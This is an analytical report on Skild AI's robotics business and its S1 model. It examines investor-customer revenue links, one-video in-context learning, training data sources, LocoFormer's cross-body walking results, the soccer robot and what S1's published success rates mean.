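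Money could therefore travel in a circle, with NVIDIA buying shares in Skild, Skild spending some of the proceeds on NVIDIA's technology, and NVIDIA or Foxconn paying Skild to automate a production line. Those payments would still be real revenue if Skild did real work at a fair price. NVIDIA also has good reasons to want the robots. Deepu Talla, its head of robotics, told Sriram that the company was building half a trillion dollars' worth of infrastructure in the United States within three to four years, and that the factories needed to be more autonomous.

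But an investor in Skild has a reason to buy from it that an ordinary manufacturer lacks. At a valuation of 140 times revenue, a shareholder with 1% of Skild would gain $1.40 on paper for every dollar a year it spent as a customer, if new investors kept paying the same multiple. That gain could exceed its spending even if the robots saved it nothing. The size of NVIDIA's stake is not public, and there is no evidence that it buys from Skild for this reason. Still, a contract with NVIDIA is weaker evidence of demand than the same contract with a company that owns no Skild shares.

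Other investors could be customers too. The Next Web lists Samsung, LG and Schneider Electric among Skild's backers, and all three run factories, though Skild has not named any of them as a buyer. Zebra is now also a shareholder, but its $9 million stake is too small to give it much reason to support Skild's sales. Investors like these can't make up most of the 60 customers, but they could account for a large share of the revenue if their contracts are big.

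SoftBank's position is more complicated because it plans to buy ABB Robotics, one of Skild's distribution partners. SoftBank Group's *Acquisition of ABB Ltd’s Robotics Business* (2025) said the deal needed approval from regulators in the European Union, China and the United States. SoftBank expected to complete it in mid-to-late 2026. On 4 November 2026, China notified SoftBank that it had prohibited the purchase of ABB's robotics business in China. Three days later, EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026) reported that the companies had not said how this affected the rest of the deal.

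ABB Robotics therefore did not belong to SoftBank when Skild announced its $100 million run rate, and anything ABB had paid Skild by then came from an independent company. ABB's managers did know that SoftBank would probably be their next owner when they agreed to work with Skild, five months after the SoftBank deal. That may have helped Skild, but it probably wasn't decisive, since Universal Robots, which belongs to the American company Teradyne, announced a similar partnership with Skild on the same day.

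## How does S1 learn a task from one video?

S1 relies on in-context learning, which means performing a new task from an example in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Language models can do this too. Suppose a hotel sorts guests' complaints with its own codes, such as K7 for noise and K9 for a cold room. An employee pastes ten complaints and their codes into a chatbot, then adds an eleventh complaint and asks for its code. The model was not trained on this scheme, but it can usually answer correctly by continuing the pattern. The ten examples are part of its context, the material it processes to produce an answer. Its weights stay the same, so the employee has to paste the examples again in a new conversation.

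Earlier language models could not do this well. A developer who wanted BERT, a Google model from 2018, to sort complaints had to collect labelled examples and fine-tune the model on them. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers showed that GPT-3 could perform many tasks after a few examples in the prompt. Skild AI thinks robotics has been "stuck in the BERT era" because each new task still needs new data and more training. It presents S1 as a step like the one from BERT to GPT-3. Pathak was more cautious when he spoke to Wessling, calling S1 a "first sign" of what might come and saying it was not quite ready for people's homes.

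### From a recording to a movement

S1 takes a video as the example in its prompt and outputs a series of robot movements. The process has four steps.

1. A person performs the task while a camera records it.
2. An operator gives the video to the model as its prompt, which puts it in the model's context.
3. The model matches the video to the scene in front of the robot. It has to work out what the person was trying to achieve, which objects correspond to those in the video, and how much of the task the robot has already done.
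4. The model outputs movements for the robot's own body. The scene changes as the robot moves, and the model goes back to matching.

S1's weights don't change during this process, so potting a plant once doesn't make the robot better at it later. The operator has to supply the video again for the robot to repeat the task, but can use a saved copy.

Skild says the model learns the matching "implicitly", which suggests that it does not write out a plan for a person to read. If so, an operator can only find out whether the robot has learned the task correctly from the video by watching it work.

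The latest camera image may not show how much of a task the robot has completed. A freshly watered plant can look much like one that still needs water, so a model that used only that image might water it twice or not at all. Skild has not said how much of the robot's recent past S1 takes into account.

A simpler system that replayed the demonstrator's hand movements would fail if the pot were somewhere else. Skild AI gives several examples of S1 departing from its video. In one, the person uses a watering can, but the robot has only a cup of water, so it waters the plant with the cup. In another, the person fills a glass with juice, but the robot's glass is already nearly full, so it only tops it up. In a third, the demonstrator drops an egg too early and makes a mess, while the robot does the same step with a controlled motion.

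Skild calls some of this "common-sense behavior", but it chose the clips and does not say how often the robot behaved less sensibly. A more modest explanation is that the training data contain many examples of people pouring from cups and handling eggs carefully, and that the model falls back on familiar movements when the video does not quite fit. That would still be useful. S1 seems to depend partly on the demonstrated movements, because in Skild's tests it performed well with moved or substituted objects but much worse when the robot had to switch to the opposite arm.

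A robot can also succeed while barely using the video. Skild quotes the AI researcher Jim Fan, who points out that a model with enough training data often "just knows" what to do in a familiar kind of scene. A robot facing a dirty plate and an open dishwasher may load the plate whatever the prompt contains. Skild therefore relies mainly on tasks that are long or missing from its training data as evidence. Its favourite example is flipping a pancake. Pathak told Wessling that the team searched its data for flipping of any kind and found none. He believes the model learned the movement from the spatula's motion in the video.

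### The plant-potting test

Skild has published a timeline for one of its tests, in which a robot potted a plant.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:54 PM | One plant and the supplies for potting it reach the office |
| 9:16 PM | The team has set up the scene and starts recording |
| 9:22 PM | The team finishes recording one first-person video |
| 9:27 PM | The robot starts the task on its own |

Skild AI counts 11 minutes, from 9:16 to 9:27. Recording the video took the first six, and the robot started five minutes later. Skild does not explain that gap. No training took place during it, but someone had to load the video and probably had to unpot the plant, since the demonstrator had just potted the only one on the list.

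Setup took 22 minutes, much of it spent moving furniture, and the robot first moved 11 minutes later, 33 minutes after the delivery. DataNorth's *Skild AI launches S1* reports that most of the 11 minutes went on scene setup, but in Skild's timeline the setup ended before the 11 minutes began.

The robot had to dig into the soil to make room for the plant, which Skild counts as a completely new behaviour. The timeline stops when the robot starts work, so it does not show how long the potting took or whether the first attempt succeeded.

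Under the usual method, an operator would have potted the plant repeatedly by teleoperation. At ten minutes per attempt, 100 recordings would take about 17 hours, before training began. NVIDIA estimates that a person would need 50 to 100 hours to collect enough examples to replace the one video S1 uses.

A factory would need longer than 11 minutes, because it would also have to check that the robot was safe, fast and reliable. Skild AI accepts that some customers will need further training "for production-level speed and reliability". In those cases, the robot can start work after learning from the video, and data from its first weeks can then be used for ordinary post-training.

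### Training a model to use a demonstration

S1 can learn a task from one video because Skild AI pre-trains it to use demonstrations. In each training episode, the model receives a demonstration of a task and must predict the actions a robot should take to do it. It gets no written instruction, so it has to identify the task from the demonstration. Adding a video to an ordinary robot policy's prompt would achieve nothing, because the policy isn't trained to use one.

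This works only if the tasks vary enough. A kitchen counter with a kettle, a mug and a sponge could be the start of making tea, washing up or clearing away. If the training data contained only tea-making at such counters, the model could predict the right actions from the camera images and ignore the demonstration. If the data contained ten equally common tasks at such counters, a model that ignored the demonstration would pick the right one about a tenth of the time. Training changes the weights to reduce these errors, which is possible only if the model uses the demonstration.

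The demonstration may also come from a different scene, camera angle or body than the robot's. If the two always matched, the model could learn to copy positions, reaching 20 centimetres to the left for a mug because the demonstrator did. Copying fails when the robot's mug is on the right, so the model has to identify the mug, work out what the person did with it, and find a way to do the same with a gripper.

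Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning, or learning to learn, and describe it as one loop inside another. The outer loop is pre-training, which adjusts the model's weights over a vast number of episodes to make it good at following demonstrations in general. The inner loop runs when the trained model receives a new demonstration and acts on it. Similarly, a cook spends years learning to follow recipes and can then follow a new one after reading it once.

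Skild has not published any equations. A simple sketch of the inner loop, which is not Skild's own, would be:

aₜ = f(D, o₁, …, oₜ; θ)

D is the demonstration, and o₁ to oₜ are the robot's observations from the start of the task up to moment t. The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, and aₜ is the action that the model, f, outputs at that moment. In the same notation, the outer loop searches for the weights that bring the model's actions as close as possible to the correct ones, rₜ, over every moment of every training episode:

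minimise over θ: the sum of error(f(D, o₁, …, oₜ; θ), rₜ)

After pre-training, Skild freezes the model's weights, θ. An operator then gives the robot a new job by changing the demonstration video, D, whereas post-training would change θ. In a vision-language-action model, D would be a sentence.

A video is harder to learn from than a sentence because it contains far more detail, much of it irrelevant, such as the pattern on a tablecloth. A model trained on little data can rely too much on such details. Skild AI saw signs of this when it trained video-prompted and language-prompted models that had the same data and design apart from the prompt. With 1,000 hours of data, the language-prompted model did better on familiar tasks, and the video-prompted model overtook it only with more data. Customers can therefore avoid collecting data only because Skild has already collected a great deal of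 it.

Skild has not explained where it gets matching demonstrations and robot episodes. A person could film a task and then repeat it by teleoperating a robot, which would be slow. Software could also pair existing recordings. NVIDIA says its Cosmos models turn video into structured descriptions for Skild. These descriptions would make it easier to find two recordings of the same task, but neither company says Skild uses them for this.

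### Four kinds of training data

Skild rates its data sources on how closely they resemble the robot that will do the work, how many different tasks and scenes they cover, and how cheaply it can collect more.

| Source | How people produce it | Closeness to the robot | Diversity | Ease of scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A person controls a real robot | High | Low | Low |
| Hand-held or glove capture | A person works with a sensor-equipped gripper or glove | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
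| First-person video | A person works while wearing a camera | Low | High | High |
| Simulation | A virtual robot practises on a computer | Moderate | Low | High |

Skild AI calls hand-held capture "UMI", after the Universal Manipulation Interface, a gripper with a camera that a person holds. Pathak spoke to Wessling about gloves instead. Both devices let people record tasks without a robot.

Skild AI's *Learning by watching human videos* (January 2026) argues that most teleoperation data come from laboratories and other places that already have robots, because teleoperation happens in real time and needs a robot on the spot. The company's earlier post, *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* (2025), claims that even the whole population of the Earth would need years to collect 100 trillion examples. "Years" looks too pessimistic, since eight billion people would need to collect 12,500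 examples each, or about 26 eight-hour days of work at a minute per example. But this assumes a robot for every person, so collecting that much data by teleoperation would still be impractical.

Video does not record force or touch. In its coffee-making test, S1 had to press a paper filter into a funnel, and no video shows how hard the person pressed. The model presumably learns about force from the other sources. Pathak told Wessling that Skild combines the sources so that the strengths of one make up for the weaknesses of another.

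In January, Skild still had to fine-tune its model for each new skill, using videos and up to an hour of robot data. S1 needs no fine-tuning or robot data, at least for a first attempt.

Skild rates simulation low on diversity, which is odd because Pathak described it to Wessling as very diverse. The two statements may refer to different kinds of diversity. A computer can easily vary the lighting, the furniture and the robot's body, and NVIDIA says Skild has trained virtual robots in thousands of environments. But someone has to build the objects and physics for each new kind of task, such as digging in soil. The low rating seems fairer for S1, which needs many different tasks more than many versions of the same one.

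Skild AI says that for every dollar it spends collecting data, it spends three on quality control, checking that each recording is precise, the task makes sense and the labels are right. It can also use data from customers' robots where their contracts permit it, according to NVIDIA.

### Why Skild built S1 this way

Skild AI gives a practical reason and a scientific one for teaching S1 a task from one video. The practical reason is that workplaces keep changing. A supplier alters a component, a factory rearranges a workstation, or a customer wants the parts assembled in a different order. If every change requires a new dataset and more post-training, Skild has to repeat that work for as long as the robot is in service. With S1, an operator can record a new video instead.

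Skild says it learned this from its customers and that S1 would probably not have become such a priority otherwise. Customers can only be part of the explanation, because Skild released LocoFormer, which uses in-context learning for walking robots, in September 2025, about two months before its first commercial deployment. Customers may have persuaded Skild to extend the idea to tasks done with arms and hands.

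The scientific reason is Skild's claim that pre-training adds little once a robot has plenty of post-training data, so its main use must be in-context learning. Skild cites *FACTR 2* (2026), by Steven Oh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Waseda University, to support this. But *FACTR 2* never compares a policy trained from scratch with a post-trained foundation model.

*FACTR 2* is about measuring force on cheap robot arms. Many of these arms have no force sensors, but they do report the electric current in their motors, which indicates how much torque, or turning force, each motor is producing. The researchers recorded an arm moving freely for ten minutes and trained a small network to predict the torque that free movement requires. When the arm touches something, the rest of the measured torque must come from the contact:

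external torque = measured torque − predicted torque for free movement

The researchers then used these estimates to find the moments just before and during contact in their recorded demonstrations. Robots tend to fail at these moments, so the researchers made them appear more often in the training data. They collected 250 demonstrations for each of five tasks, such as assembling LEGO blocks and screwing a cap onto a container, and ran each policy 20 times per task. Their method beat earlier ways of using force data by more than 17% on task progress, which is roughly the share of a task's stages that the robot completes.

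*FACTR 2* did not test a fine-tuned robot foundation model, so its results cannot establish whether one would have done better. The "VLA" in TA-VLA, one of the methods compared, stands for vision-language-action model, but the researchers used only that method's extra training objective. Every policy began with an untrained action head, the part of the network that outputs movements. The policies were not trained entirely from scratch, because they all used DINOv3, an image network that Meta had pre-trained.

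The experiments show that a policy with no robot pre-training can learn delicate work from a few hundred demonstrations. With the best settings for each task, the new method scored between 77% and 93% on task progress. These results are compatible with Skild's claim but weak evidence for it. The mismatch is strange, because Pathak co-wrote the paper. Skild may have had other results in mind, and the claim could still be true.

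Skild expects each deployment to need less specialised training as its general model improves, which would make pre-training useful even for robots that still go through post-training. A robot that can start a new task 11 minutes after someone begins filming is useful whether or not it also needs post-training.

### What Skild has not published

Skild AI introduced S1 in a blog post with charts and videos, not in a technical paper. The post does not give the model's architecture, its number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) or the total amount of training data. Outside researchers therefore cannot rebuild S1 or work out how much of its performance comes from the training method and how much from the quantity of data.

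The architecture matters because video contains so much data. At 30 images a second, the six-minute plant-potting video would contain 10,800 images. Skild has not said whether S1 processes all of them, selects some or compresses them. In 2025, the Skild Brain had a slower level that decided on movements and navigation, and a faster one that turned those decisions into joint angles and motor torques. Skild has not said whether S1 kept this arrangement.

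The only indication of how much data Skild has is Pathak's remark to Wessling about searching "all of our millions of hours of data". For its comparison of video and language prompts, Skild used up to 100,000 hours from a filtered part of its collection. That is as much as 50 people could record in a year of full-time work, but at most 5% of a collection of two million hours or more. Those millions of hours may be largely simulation, though, so a total would mean little without a breakdown by source. NVIDIA says Skild can generate a thousand years of simulated experience, or nearly nine million hours, within days.

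Skild promised in August that later posts would explain how it trained S1, but its two September posts do not. The first covers revenue and deployment. The second, Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026), lists the same four data sources and then describes a later stage of training, in which a robot learned to play soccer. The policy played against recent versions of itself in simulation for the equivalent of 140 years before Skild transferred it to a humanoid robot. Skild argues for this stage by saying that a model trained on human data is "capped at human capability".

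The soccer robot learned by reinforcement learning rather than from one video. In this form of trial and error, a program receives a reward for success, here for scoring goals, and training changes its weights based on those rewards. The robot first practised dribbling and kicking with a human reference for each drill, according to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years* (2026).

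It is unclear how much S1 contributed to the soccer robot. Skild AI refers to "a strong base model like S1", but also says that the policy could barely walk in its first few simulated months. About three weeks earlier, Wessling reported that Skild had not yet had time to scale the model to humanoids.

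## Can one model control any robot body?

Skild's broadest claim is that a single model can run any robot. Gupta told The Next Web that the company's motto is "any task, any hardware, one brain". According to the resulting profile, the model works with dozens of body types, including arms, forklifts and humanoids. The published evidence is much narrower. It is strongest for walking, and most of the walking evidence comes from LocoFormer, a model that Skild released in 2025. For S1, Skild has published results only for handling objects.

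### Why a new body is a problem

A walking controller typically outputs a target angle for every motor, many times a second. A four-legged robot with three motors in each leg needs 12 angles, and a humanoid may need more than 20. The seventh angle might bend the four-legged robot's left rear knee but turn the humanoid's hip, so the same output could tip the humanoid over.

Agreeing on an order for the joints fixes only that first difficulty. A command that swings a light leg may barely move a heavy one, and a battery mounted high on the back changes where the feet must land. The same shoulder and elbow angles that bring one arm's gripper to a mug leave a shorter arm's gripper in mid-air. Sensors also differ, so one robot may have a camera in its head and another may have one on its wrist.

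Engineers usually measure one robot carefully and train a controller on a simulated copy. They could instead train a controller for many robots and give it a description of each body. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) argue that this still takes a lot of measuring, and that the description becomes inaccurate as parts wear. Their controller gets no description and has to infer what kind of body it is controlling from how the robot responds to its commands.

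### How LocoFormer works

All three researchers work at Skild. They wrote a program that generates two-legged and four-legged simulated robots, with and without wheels. The program varies the joints and their order, the mass, the centre of mass and the strength of the motors' response, among other things. It copies the general design of real legged robots but not the exact measurements of any commercial model. The policy trained on about 100,000 of these bodies. Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) puts the total practice at 1,000 years of simulated time, or under four days per body.

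All robot bodies share one long list of possible joints. The policy outputs a target position for every joint on the list, and each robot uses only the targets that match its own motors. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by rewarding it for moving at the commanded speed and staying upright, and penalizing it for wasting torque or moving jerkily.

The unusual part is what happens after a fall. Most training setups wipe the policy's memory and start again. LocoFormer gets several attempts, or trials, with the same body and remembers the earlier ones. Training maximises the expected reward over the whole series:

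J(θ) = E[ Σᵢ Σₜ γ^(t + Hᵢ₋₁) · R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here θ stands for the policy's weights, i counts the trials, and t counts the time steps within a trial. R is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. Hᵢ₋₁ is the number of steps in earlier trials, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. Because the sum runs across trials, a policy that uses its first fall to walk better in the second trial scores higher than one that falls the same way twice. In the large training runs, the researchers replaced the fixed number of trials with a random amount of practice time before a final trial.

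This only helps if the policy can remember far enough back. Earlier walking policies used a few hundred milliseconds of experience. LocoFormer uses a type of network called Transformer-XL, which divides its history into segments and keeps stored results from the previous one. Each layer of the network can use the layer below's results from one segment earlier, so information from further back reaches the upper layers. With six layers and segments of 128 steps, the longest possible memory is:

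(6 + 1) × 128 = 896 steps, or about 18 seconds at 50 steps a second

To test whether the policy was identifying its body, the researchers ran it on four humanoid designs in 4,096 simulated trials and recorded the average output of the network's second layer. The outputs looked alike during the first second but had separated into distinct clusters by five seconds. This suggests that the policy was identifying its body, but different bodies also produce different joint readings, which could separate the outputs even if the policy had inferred little. The policy also walked better after a few seconds of experience, which is stronger evidence.

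### Results on unfamiliar robots

Liu and colleagues tested the policy on simulated versions of ten real robots that were not in its training data. They ran each robot in 1,000 environments with rough ground and randomised physical properties. The score measures how far the robot travelled towards a random goal, from 0 to 1. The table shows six of the ten robots, with averages for all ten.

| Robot | LocoFormer, no practice | LocoFormer, 5 seconds' practice | GRU | Body description, short memory | Specialist |
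|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1, humanoid | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Berkeley Humanoid | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| TRON1, two legs, no ankles | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Unitree A1, four legs | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Spot, four legs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Unitree Go2-W, wheeled | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Average of all ten | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

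The GRU is an older kind of network that carries forward a running summary of the past. It trained the same way as LocoFormer but did badly, so varied training bodies were not enough without the right network. The next policy received a description of each body but could look back only 64 steps, or 1.3 seconds at the same control rate. The specialist trained directly on the test robot.

LocoFormer came close to the specialists without training on these robots. Its advantage over the short-memory policy varied by robot. On Spot and the A1, the two were nearly equal. Much of the gap between their averages comes from TRON1, and without it the short-memory policy would average 0.86. Long memory seems to matter most on robots that fall over easily.

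The ten "unfamiliar" robots all walk or roll on two or four legs, like the ones in training, although some have details that the generator could not produce, such as the Berkeley Humanoid's angled hip joints. The test shows that the policy can control new legged robots similar to those in training, but it doesn't show whether the policy can control a forklift or an arm on a workbench.

Academic work supports the general method. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, Ai, Dai and colleagues trained one policy on about 1,000 generated bodies, including six-legged ones. The policy then controlled real robots without further training, even after changes to their joint limits.

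Training one model for many robot bodies can take more computing than training a specialist for each. LocoFormer took about 500 times as much computing as one specialist. Liu and colleagues point out that this is very little when divided among 100,000 bodies, but nearly all of those bodies exist only in simulation. A company with 20 real robot designs could train 20 specialists with 4% of the computing. A stronger argument for LocoFormer is that it can keep controlling a robot when the robot's body changes.

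### Damaged robots

The researchers also ran LocoFormer on four real Unitree robots: the G1 and H1 humanoids, the four-legged Go2 and the wheeled Go2-W. They then changed the robots, sometimes while the robots were moving.

- They locked one of the Go2's knees in software. The robot tipped forwards, shifted its weight onto the other three legs, and was walking again after two or three seconds. No three-legged robot had appeared in training.
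- They locked the wheels of a rolling Go2-W. It switched to walking, then went back to rolling when they unlocked the wheels.
- They attached stilts to a robot's legs. It took a few unsteady steps before settling into a stable walk.
- They cut off a robot's lower legs. It stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then found that it could move by swinging its thighs widely. A caption in the paper gives the time as "tens of seconds".
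- They started a four-legged robot upright on its back legs, which end in a small point instead of a foot. It fell twice and walked on the third attempt.

The demonstrations are striking, but Liu and colleagues report no success rates for the real robots, so it is unclear whether the robot with the locked knee recovered every time or once in ten attempts. Skild AI says a specialist controller flipped over after the researchers cut the legs, but does not say how often this happened.

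According to the project page for *LocoFormer* (2025), the policy may not adapt fast enough to a sudden change on some difficult bodies, partly because each body stayed the same throughout a training episode. It can then use the failure to do better on the next attempt. That is fine in a laboratory, but a robot carrying a tray of glasses may break them on the first attempt.

Adaptation could still save customers money. NVIDIA says the Skild Brain has worked on robots costing $4,000 to $15,000, compared with more than $250,000 for conventional custom systems. Cheap robots have less precise motors and sensors, so they benefit more from a controller that tolerates variation.

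### The soccer robot

Skild's soccer robot, presented in September 2026, learned in simulation. It first practiced drills with human references, then played more than 140 years of matches against itself. According to Humanoids Daily, each drill had its own reward, and the model produced an angle for each of the humanoid's joints 50 times a second.

The policy's only objective in the matches was to score, and its opponents improved along with it. Skild AI reports that dribbling past a defender, shielding the ball and tackling emerged in this stage without separate rewards. Takahashi (2026) adds in *Skild AI teaches S1 robot to play soccer* that there was some passing in early games with four players.

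Skild's phrase "no human demonstrations" applies only to the matches, since the drills had already used human references. Other robot soccer researchers also start with human movement. *Learning Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a system that first copies kicks from human players and later learns to combine them with what the robot perceives.

The order of events in Skild's account is a little confusing. A model that had already learned to dribble should have been able to walk, but this one could barely walk at first. It could get up after a fall by the time it was "college-aged", after roughly 20 simulated years. Perhaps the 140 years include the drills, or perhaps the early matches disrupted what the model had learned.

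The video shows a real Unitree G1 playing against a person, and Skild says the policy can also play other robots. The only substantial number in the announcement, 140 years, measures the amount of training rather than the quality of play. Skild gave no match results, shooting accuracy or number of falls, and it has not yet explained how it transferred the policy from simulation. The video is good evidence that the policy can work on a real humanoid, but it doesn't show how well the policy usually plays.

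A soccer-playing robot is also only one type of body. In work published in 2024, Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to teach miniature humanoids one-on-one soccer, so a robot can play soccer without a model that works on every machine.

### Which results belong to S1?

Pathak told Wessling in August that Skild's model was "omni-bodied" and could work on a four-legged robot, a humanoid or a fixed arm. But he said the results with broken limbs came from an earlier version, because Skild had not yet scaled S1 to humanoids.

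| Work | Bodies shown | Published measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Walking by camera, August 2025 | Humanoid | None |
| LocoFormer, September 2025 | Ten simulated robots, four real ones | Distance scores in simulation, recovery times on real robots |
| S1, August 2026 | At least one two-armed robot, model unstated | Success rates for handling objects |
| Soccer, September 2026 | Unitree G1 | None for quality of play |

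Skild AI's *One Model, Any Scenario* (2025) shows a humanoid using camera images and feedback from its joints to climb stairs and cross obstacles. The model, which predates S1 by a year, was the fast, lower level of the Skild Brain.

S1 watches a person's hands and moves a robot's arms, so it does work across two very different bodies, but that doesn't show whether it can switch between different robots. DataNorth notes that Skild has not named the robots it used to evaluate S1, so outsiders can't tell whether the results cover several designs or one.

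The soccer work, which came three weeks after Pathak's remark, does not show that S1 can watch a video of a new task and perform it with a humanoid's body. Takahashi and Humanoids Daily both describe the player as S1, but Skild's own post is vaguer. Even if Skild started from S1's weights, it then trained them extensively for one game on one humanoid. Skild has not compared the soccer policy with one that began from an untrained network, which would show how much S1 helped.

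### Do walking and handling share one set of weights?

Skild AI has not disclosed whether one model can control any robot body. It says that one set of weights produced every example in its S1 announcement, but those examples all involve handling objects. LocoFormer also used one policy for all its robots, but only for walking and rolling. No published Skild experiment shows the same weights being used for both handling objects and locomotion.

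"One brain" may mean more than one neural network. The 2025 Skild Brain already consisted of two policies, one slower and one faster, and Skild AI said that it "fine-tuned and distilled" the model for deployment. Distilling means training a smaller network to imitate a larger one. Customers could therefore be running different networks derived from the same general model.

That would still be useful, and customers have little reason to care how many networks the product contains. The number matters more for Skild's argument that every robot in service makes the others better. If walking and handling use separate networks, data from a robot dog's patrols may not help an arm that assembles servers. Skild could test this by training one handling model with data from walking robots and another without it, then comparing the two on the same tasks.

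LocoFormer's success in controlling legs doesn't show that one model could also control any robot's hands. A simulator can produce any number of bodies and patches of rough ground, and "move at this speed" is a simple goal to reward. Handling objects involves many more goals, and the objects themselves vary. Liu and colleagues think their method could extend to other skills where developers can generate enough data, but they acknowledge that they designed their range of robots manually and that this may be hard to do for other skills.

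The lack of a humanoid version of S1 probably matters little to Skild's business for now. The company attributes only a tenth of its revenue to mobility, its best-documented factory project uses two-armed robots, and Gupta says that humanoid hardware is not ready for deployment.

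## How often does S1 succeed, and how good are the tests?

In Skild's main test, a model prompted with one video of an unseen task got about 66% of the steps right, while a matching model prompted with text got 9%. Skild has not published how often the robot finished a whole task.

### The controlled study

Skild AI compared video and text prompts by training pairs of models, one given a video of the task and the other given text. The two models in each pair had the same training data, amount of computing and architecture, apart from the part that takes in the prompt. Skild trained them on between 1,000 and 100,000 hours of data and tested them on two sets of tasks, one drawn from the pre-training data and one unseen.

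| Tasks | Training data | Video prompt | Text prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 1,000 hours | 43% | 53% |
| Seen | 100,000 hours | 96% | 89% |
| Unseen | 100,000 hours | 66% | 9% |

The 96% and 89% come from Kira (2026), *Skild AI S1*, an article on the website of the software company eesel. The 96% is in Skild's chart but not in its text. Skild does write that the video-prompted model overtakes the other on seen tasks as the data grow, which is consistent with both figures.

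With enough data, text prompts work nearly as well as video prompts on familiar tasks, so a customer whose work already appears in Skild's training data would gain little from video. Skild attributes the remaining gap to the ambiguity of written instructions. Text prompts have a bigger problem on unseen tasks. "Flip the pancake" helps only if training has connected those words with a movement, and there may be no short instruction for a long sequence that was not in the training data.

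The 66% may not be S1's score. Skild trained the models in the study on a filtered part of its data, and it does not say whether the largest video-prompted model is S1 or a related model trained on less data. NVIDIA and most of the press attribute the result to S1. If Skild trained S1 on more data, S1 could well do better.

### What does 66% per step mean?

Skild graded every step separately and averaged the results across tasks. When the robot failed a step, a person corrected the mistake so that the robot could try the next step. Without that help, a robot that spilled the soil in step two could not have been tested on the remaining steps.

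This is a sensible way to compare two models, but, as Mossalgue points out in *Skild’s S1 aims to cut robot training time with a single video*, it leaves open how often the robot could complete an entire job alone. Suppose a task has ten steps, and each succeeds 66% of the time regardless of what happened in the others. The chance that all ten succeed is:

0.66¹⁰ ≈ 0.016, or 1.6%

The table repeats the calculation for other rates. It also includes a 24-step task because Skild says its longest tasks span dozens of steps.

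| Per-step rate | All 10 steps succeed | All 24 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | Practically never | Practically never |
| 66% | 1.6% | 0.005% |
| 89% | 31% | 6% |
| 96% | 66% | 38% |
| 99% | 90% | 79% |

Real runs will not follow this formula exactly, partly because S1 can retry. Skild says that S1 often tries again after a failure, and did so even on an unseen task, assembling a skateboard wheel. If 66% is the success rate for a first attempt, and S1 always gets a second attempt with the same odds after a failure, the per-step rate rises to 1 − 0.34² = 88%. The robot would then finish 29% of ten-step tasks. But the 66% already includes retries if Skild counted a step as correct whenever S1 eventually completed it. Skild doesn't say how it counted.

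Steps are also not independent. At best, a robot with a 66% per-step success rate finishes 66% of its tasks, if it gets every step right in those runs and every step wrong in the others. At worst, it never finishes a ten-step task, because one step always fails while the other nine succeed 73% of the time, which still averages 66%.

Some tasks may also be much easier than others. If S1 got 99% of steps right on half the tasks and 33% on the other half, its average would be 66%, but it would finish about 90% of ten-step runs on the easy tasks and almost none on the hard ones. A customer could do well with that robot by using it only for the easy tasks. Results for each task would show whether S1's success varies this much, but Skild has published only the average.

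The human help could slightly inflate the 66% success rate. A person who resets the scene probably leaves it tidier than the robot would, which makes the next step easier than in an unaided run.

The average number of failures does not depend on whether steps fail independently. At a 66% success rate per step, the robot fails an average of 3.4 steps in a ten-step task, and someone has to step in each time. In a ten-minute plant-potting task with 24 steps, that is about eight interventions, or one every 75 seconds, so someone would have to stand beside the robot the whole time. At the 96% reported for seen tasks, the same job would need about one intervention.

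### Changes to the scene

Skild AI also tested how well the models cope when the scene changes, using five levels.

| Level | Change to the scene |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | All objects moved by 15 cm and turned by 30° |
| 3 | All objects moved by 30 cm and turned by 45° |
| 4 | Different objects with the same uses, at heights that vary by about 15 cm |
| 5 | Objects placed so that the robot must do half its actions with the opposite arm |

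Skild used these levels in two experiments. In the first, the levels described how far the scene was from the training data. Skild ran both kinds of model on a familiar task that had little variety in that data. At level 5, the text-prompted model's success rate fell by up to three times as much as the video-prompted model's. The text-prompted model could handle small shifts but not changes that required new movements.

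In the second, the levels measured how much the scene differed from the one in the video, and Skild kept the training conditions fixed. The video-prompted model still worked when objects were moved or even replaced with substitutes, and got much worse only at level 5.

The results suggest that an operator should not need to record a new video after moving a tray of parts by 30 cm, but probably does after moving it to the robot's other side, because the robot then has to use its other arm. Recording takes only minutes, so this is a small burden as long as someone notices that the old video no longer matches the setup.

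The first experiment gave the video-prompted model an advantage. Skild says such a model can easily be prompted with a plan suited to the changed scene, which suggests it received a new video showing how to do the job there. A sentence such as "put the cup on the shelf" would be the same in every scene. Some of the difference may therefore come from the extra information rather than a more robust model. The experiment also covered only one task.

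While the robot was working, Skild also swapped objects, changed the lighting and slid objects away as the robot reached for them. Skild reports that S1 still completed the task, but does not give the number of attempts.

### One video or 380 examples

The best evidence that S1 could save customers work is a comparison with post-training. Skild AI post-trained the text-prompted model on unseen tasks, using between one and 2,000 examples recorded by teleoperation. The post-trained model needed roughly 380 examples to match the 66% success rate that the video-prompted model reached with one video. With 2,000 examples, it reached 86%.

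Skild estimated the 380 figure by drawing a line between the points it had measured and reading off where the line crossed 66%.

NVIDIA's estimate of 50 to 100 hours to collect 380 examples works out to about 8 to 16 minutes each, which is plausible for tasks that take several minutes plus the time to reset the scene. At the same pace, 2,000 examples would take roughly 260 to 530 hours. A customer who wanted 86% would need one person to operate the robot full-time for six to thirteen weeks.

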